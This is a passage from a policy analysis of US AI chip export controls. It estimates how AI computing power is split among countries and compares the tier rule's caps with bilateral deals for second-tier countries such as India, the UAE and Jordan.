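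None of this is a promise of chips. Commentators in India disagreed about the group's purpose, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that some called it a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Later events suggest that membership offers little protection from American export controls. BIS imposed a licence requirement on Singapore eleven months after it attended the launch. Qatar is also a member, and its companies need licences under the restored 2023 rules.

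The United States can also cut off access to AI models. In June 2026, shortly before Pax Silica's second summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign citizens, including those living in the United States, from its two newest models, according to The National. The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, but a hospital or ministry that had built a service on them would have had to find a substitute immediately. When India joined Pax Silica in February, Helberg had said that the signatories "say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026).

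### Where the computing power is

Researchers have tried several ways of measuring how AI computing power is spread among countries. They mostly agree that very little of it is outside the United States and China.

The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production figures to work out where AI chips ended up. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18% to all other countries combined.

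An earlier count added up individual GPU clusters using news reports and company announcements. For May 2025, it put about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. This method misses unannounced clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in the data as lower bounds. The difference between 10% and 15% therefore does not show that China's share fell.

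For its third count, Epoch AI looks for data centres in satellite images and building permits. Its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The method works well for checking whether an announced giant site exists, but it would miss a cluster of 500 chips in a Nairobi office building.

Many data centres outside the United States belong to American companies. Epoch AI estimates from records of large companies' chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If Microsoft installs GB300s in Abu Dhabi, they count for the UAE by location and for the United States by ownership. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare location and ownership across the whole supply chain and point out that neither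 alone gives a government control.

A country with few chips can still rent more, though often only from abroad. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the large providers' public cloud regions in 2024 and found them in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. They called countries with no GPUs for rent a "Compute Desert".

The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that low- and middle-income countries hold 23% of global data-centre capacity. This figure includes ordinary data centres, and it includes China, which the bank classes as a middle-income country. The other low- and middle-income countries' share of AI chips must be far smaller.

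### Which countries would have come near the cap

By early 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If 18% of them were outside the United States and China, that would be about 2.7 million. An equal split among 190 countries would give each about 14,000, well under the country allocation of 50,000, though a few countries actually have most of these chips.

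| Country | What is known | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the allocation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| India | One data centre that Reliance plans for 2027 | 1.1 million | 22 |
| Malaysia | Megaspeed's imports to November 2025, mainly for Malaysian sites | At least 136,000 | 2.7 |
| UAE | G42's licence of November 2025 | 132,000 | 2.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's licence of November 2025 | 132,000 | 2.6 |
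| Poland | Advanced GPUs installed by early 2025 | About 5,000 | 0.1 |

The table mixes plans, imports, licences and installed chips, so it can show only which countries were in range of the cap. Saudi Arabia, for example, had licences for far more chips than it was running. Brazil might belong near the top if the giant campus that a company there has proposed gets built.

Most other second-tier countries would have run out of money long before they used up their allocation. The chips alone would have cost about $1.25 billion, with buildings, cooling and power on top, and few developing countries could spend that much on chips. By comparison, America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins et al., which is more than $1.25 billion a day. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from the World Bank's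 private-investment arm, the IFC, found that costs tend to rise faster with size in upper-middle-income countries than in rich ones.

Electricity would have stopped some countries even if they had the money. A cluster of 1,024 H100s needs 1.57 to 2.35 megawatts, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). For 50,000 H100s, this gives

$$\frac{50{,}000}{1{,}024} \times (1.57 \text{ to } 2.35) \approx 77 \text{ to } 115 \text{ megawatts}$$

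Over a year that is 0.7 to 1 terawatt-hours, more than Chad generates.

Countries with modest budgets could do useful work with far fewer chips. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model on H100s for $8–14 million. That money would buy at most 320 to 560 H100s, well below the 1,700 a year that the tier rule let a single buyer import without a licence. Training on Nvidia's older A100s would cost $19–32 million, so a country that cannot get newer chips would pay more for the same result.

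The cap would have mattered to more countries over time. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a fixed quantity equal to 1% of yearly sales in 2025 would be 0.16% in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, enough to fill forty country allocations.

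### Caps, deals and the countries with neither

After May 2025, most second-tier countries had neither a cap nor a deal, so any comparison of the two systems needs a third category for them.

| | Tier rule | Bilateral compute deal | No deal and no licence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | All second-tier countries | UAE, Saudi Arabia | Poland, India, Kenya |
| Predictability | Published limits, but only to 2027 | Most terms secret, and quantities can depend on the next licence | No limit, and no assurance that this will last |
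| Price of entry | A certificate for small orders, strict security for large sites | Investment pledges and security commitments | The market price |
| Room to buy from China | Little for approved data centres | Little for Humain and G42, which made promises about Chinese equipment | No formal promise, but American penalties are possible for using Huawei's AI chips |
| Exposure to a change of mind | BIS could amend the rule or withdraw a company's approval | BIS can withhold licences or let an exemption lapse | The commerce secretary can add the country to the licence list |

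The freedom to buy Chinese chips has little value at present, because a country would have trouble finding enough of them to buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the largest American data centre.

Chinese models are easier to get. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services abroad give Chinese developers a way to spread their models. An Indonesian company can run a Chinese open model on Nvidia chips without asking either government for permission. Bresnick thinks this undermines President Trump's aims, but it gives a country that depends on American hardware a useful kind of independence. The tier rule would also have allowed this, since BIS placed no new restriction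 on running finished models.

Countries in every column have little protection against a change of policy in Washington. The tier rule lasted four months. The five countries on the licence list were all in the third column, which looks the safest, until November 2026. A government with a deal at least has officials it can call in Washington and investments it can slow down.

### Do deals widen access?

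Supporters of the new approach can argue that it lets some countries obtain more chips. India and Poland can plan projects that the caps would have limited, and the UAE has been promised far more than its allocation. Pax Silica and the export programme are also open to some countries that are not rich, such as India and the Philippines. A small state that buys a ready-made package would not first have to offer a trillion dollars of investment.

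However, much of this gain came from dropping the caps and would have come without any deals. The deals have gone to states with something to offer, such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had capital, energy and military value. Jordan can't offer anything comparable. Its companies come under the same 2023 licence requirement as Saudi ones, and they lost the tier rule's exemption for small orders when BIS repealed the rule.

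Scarcity increases rich buyers' advantage. CNAS (2026) wrote in May that chip production was limiting the growth of AI computing, and that this gave the United States more leverage over where chips go. It warned that rising prices could shut out scientists even in America. If factories cannot make more chips, a Gulf order for several hundred thousand leaves fewer for everyone else, and a health ministry in a poor country is unlikely to outbid a sovereign wealth fund.

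Equal caps would have done less about this than it might seem. They only limited how many chips a country could buy, and BIS reserved none for countries that could not pay. If the cap had stopped the UAE from buying chips, American cloud companies would probably have taken most of them. Poor countries might have gained a little from lower prices and from the delay that the caps imposed on their richer neighbours, but the rule provided no money for countries such as Chad to build data centres.

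The World Bank recommends that the poorest countries start with small models that run on ordinary devices, rather than with chips. It cites a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message and costs as little as $5 per student. Such projects need few or no advanced chips. The countries that lost most from the end of the tiers are probably those in between, such as Jordan, whose universities and companies might afford a few hundred H100s but now need a licence even for those.
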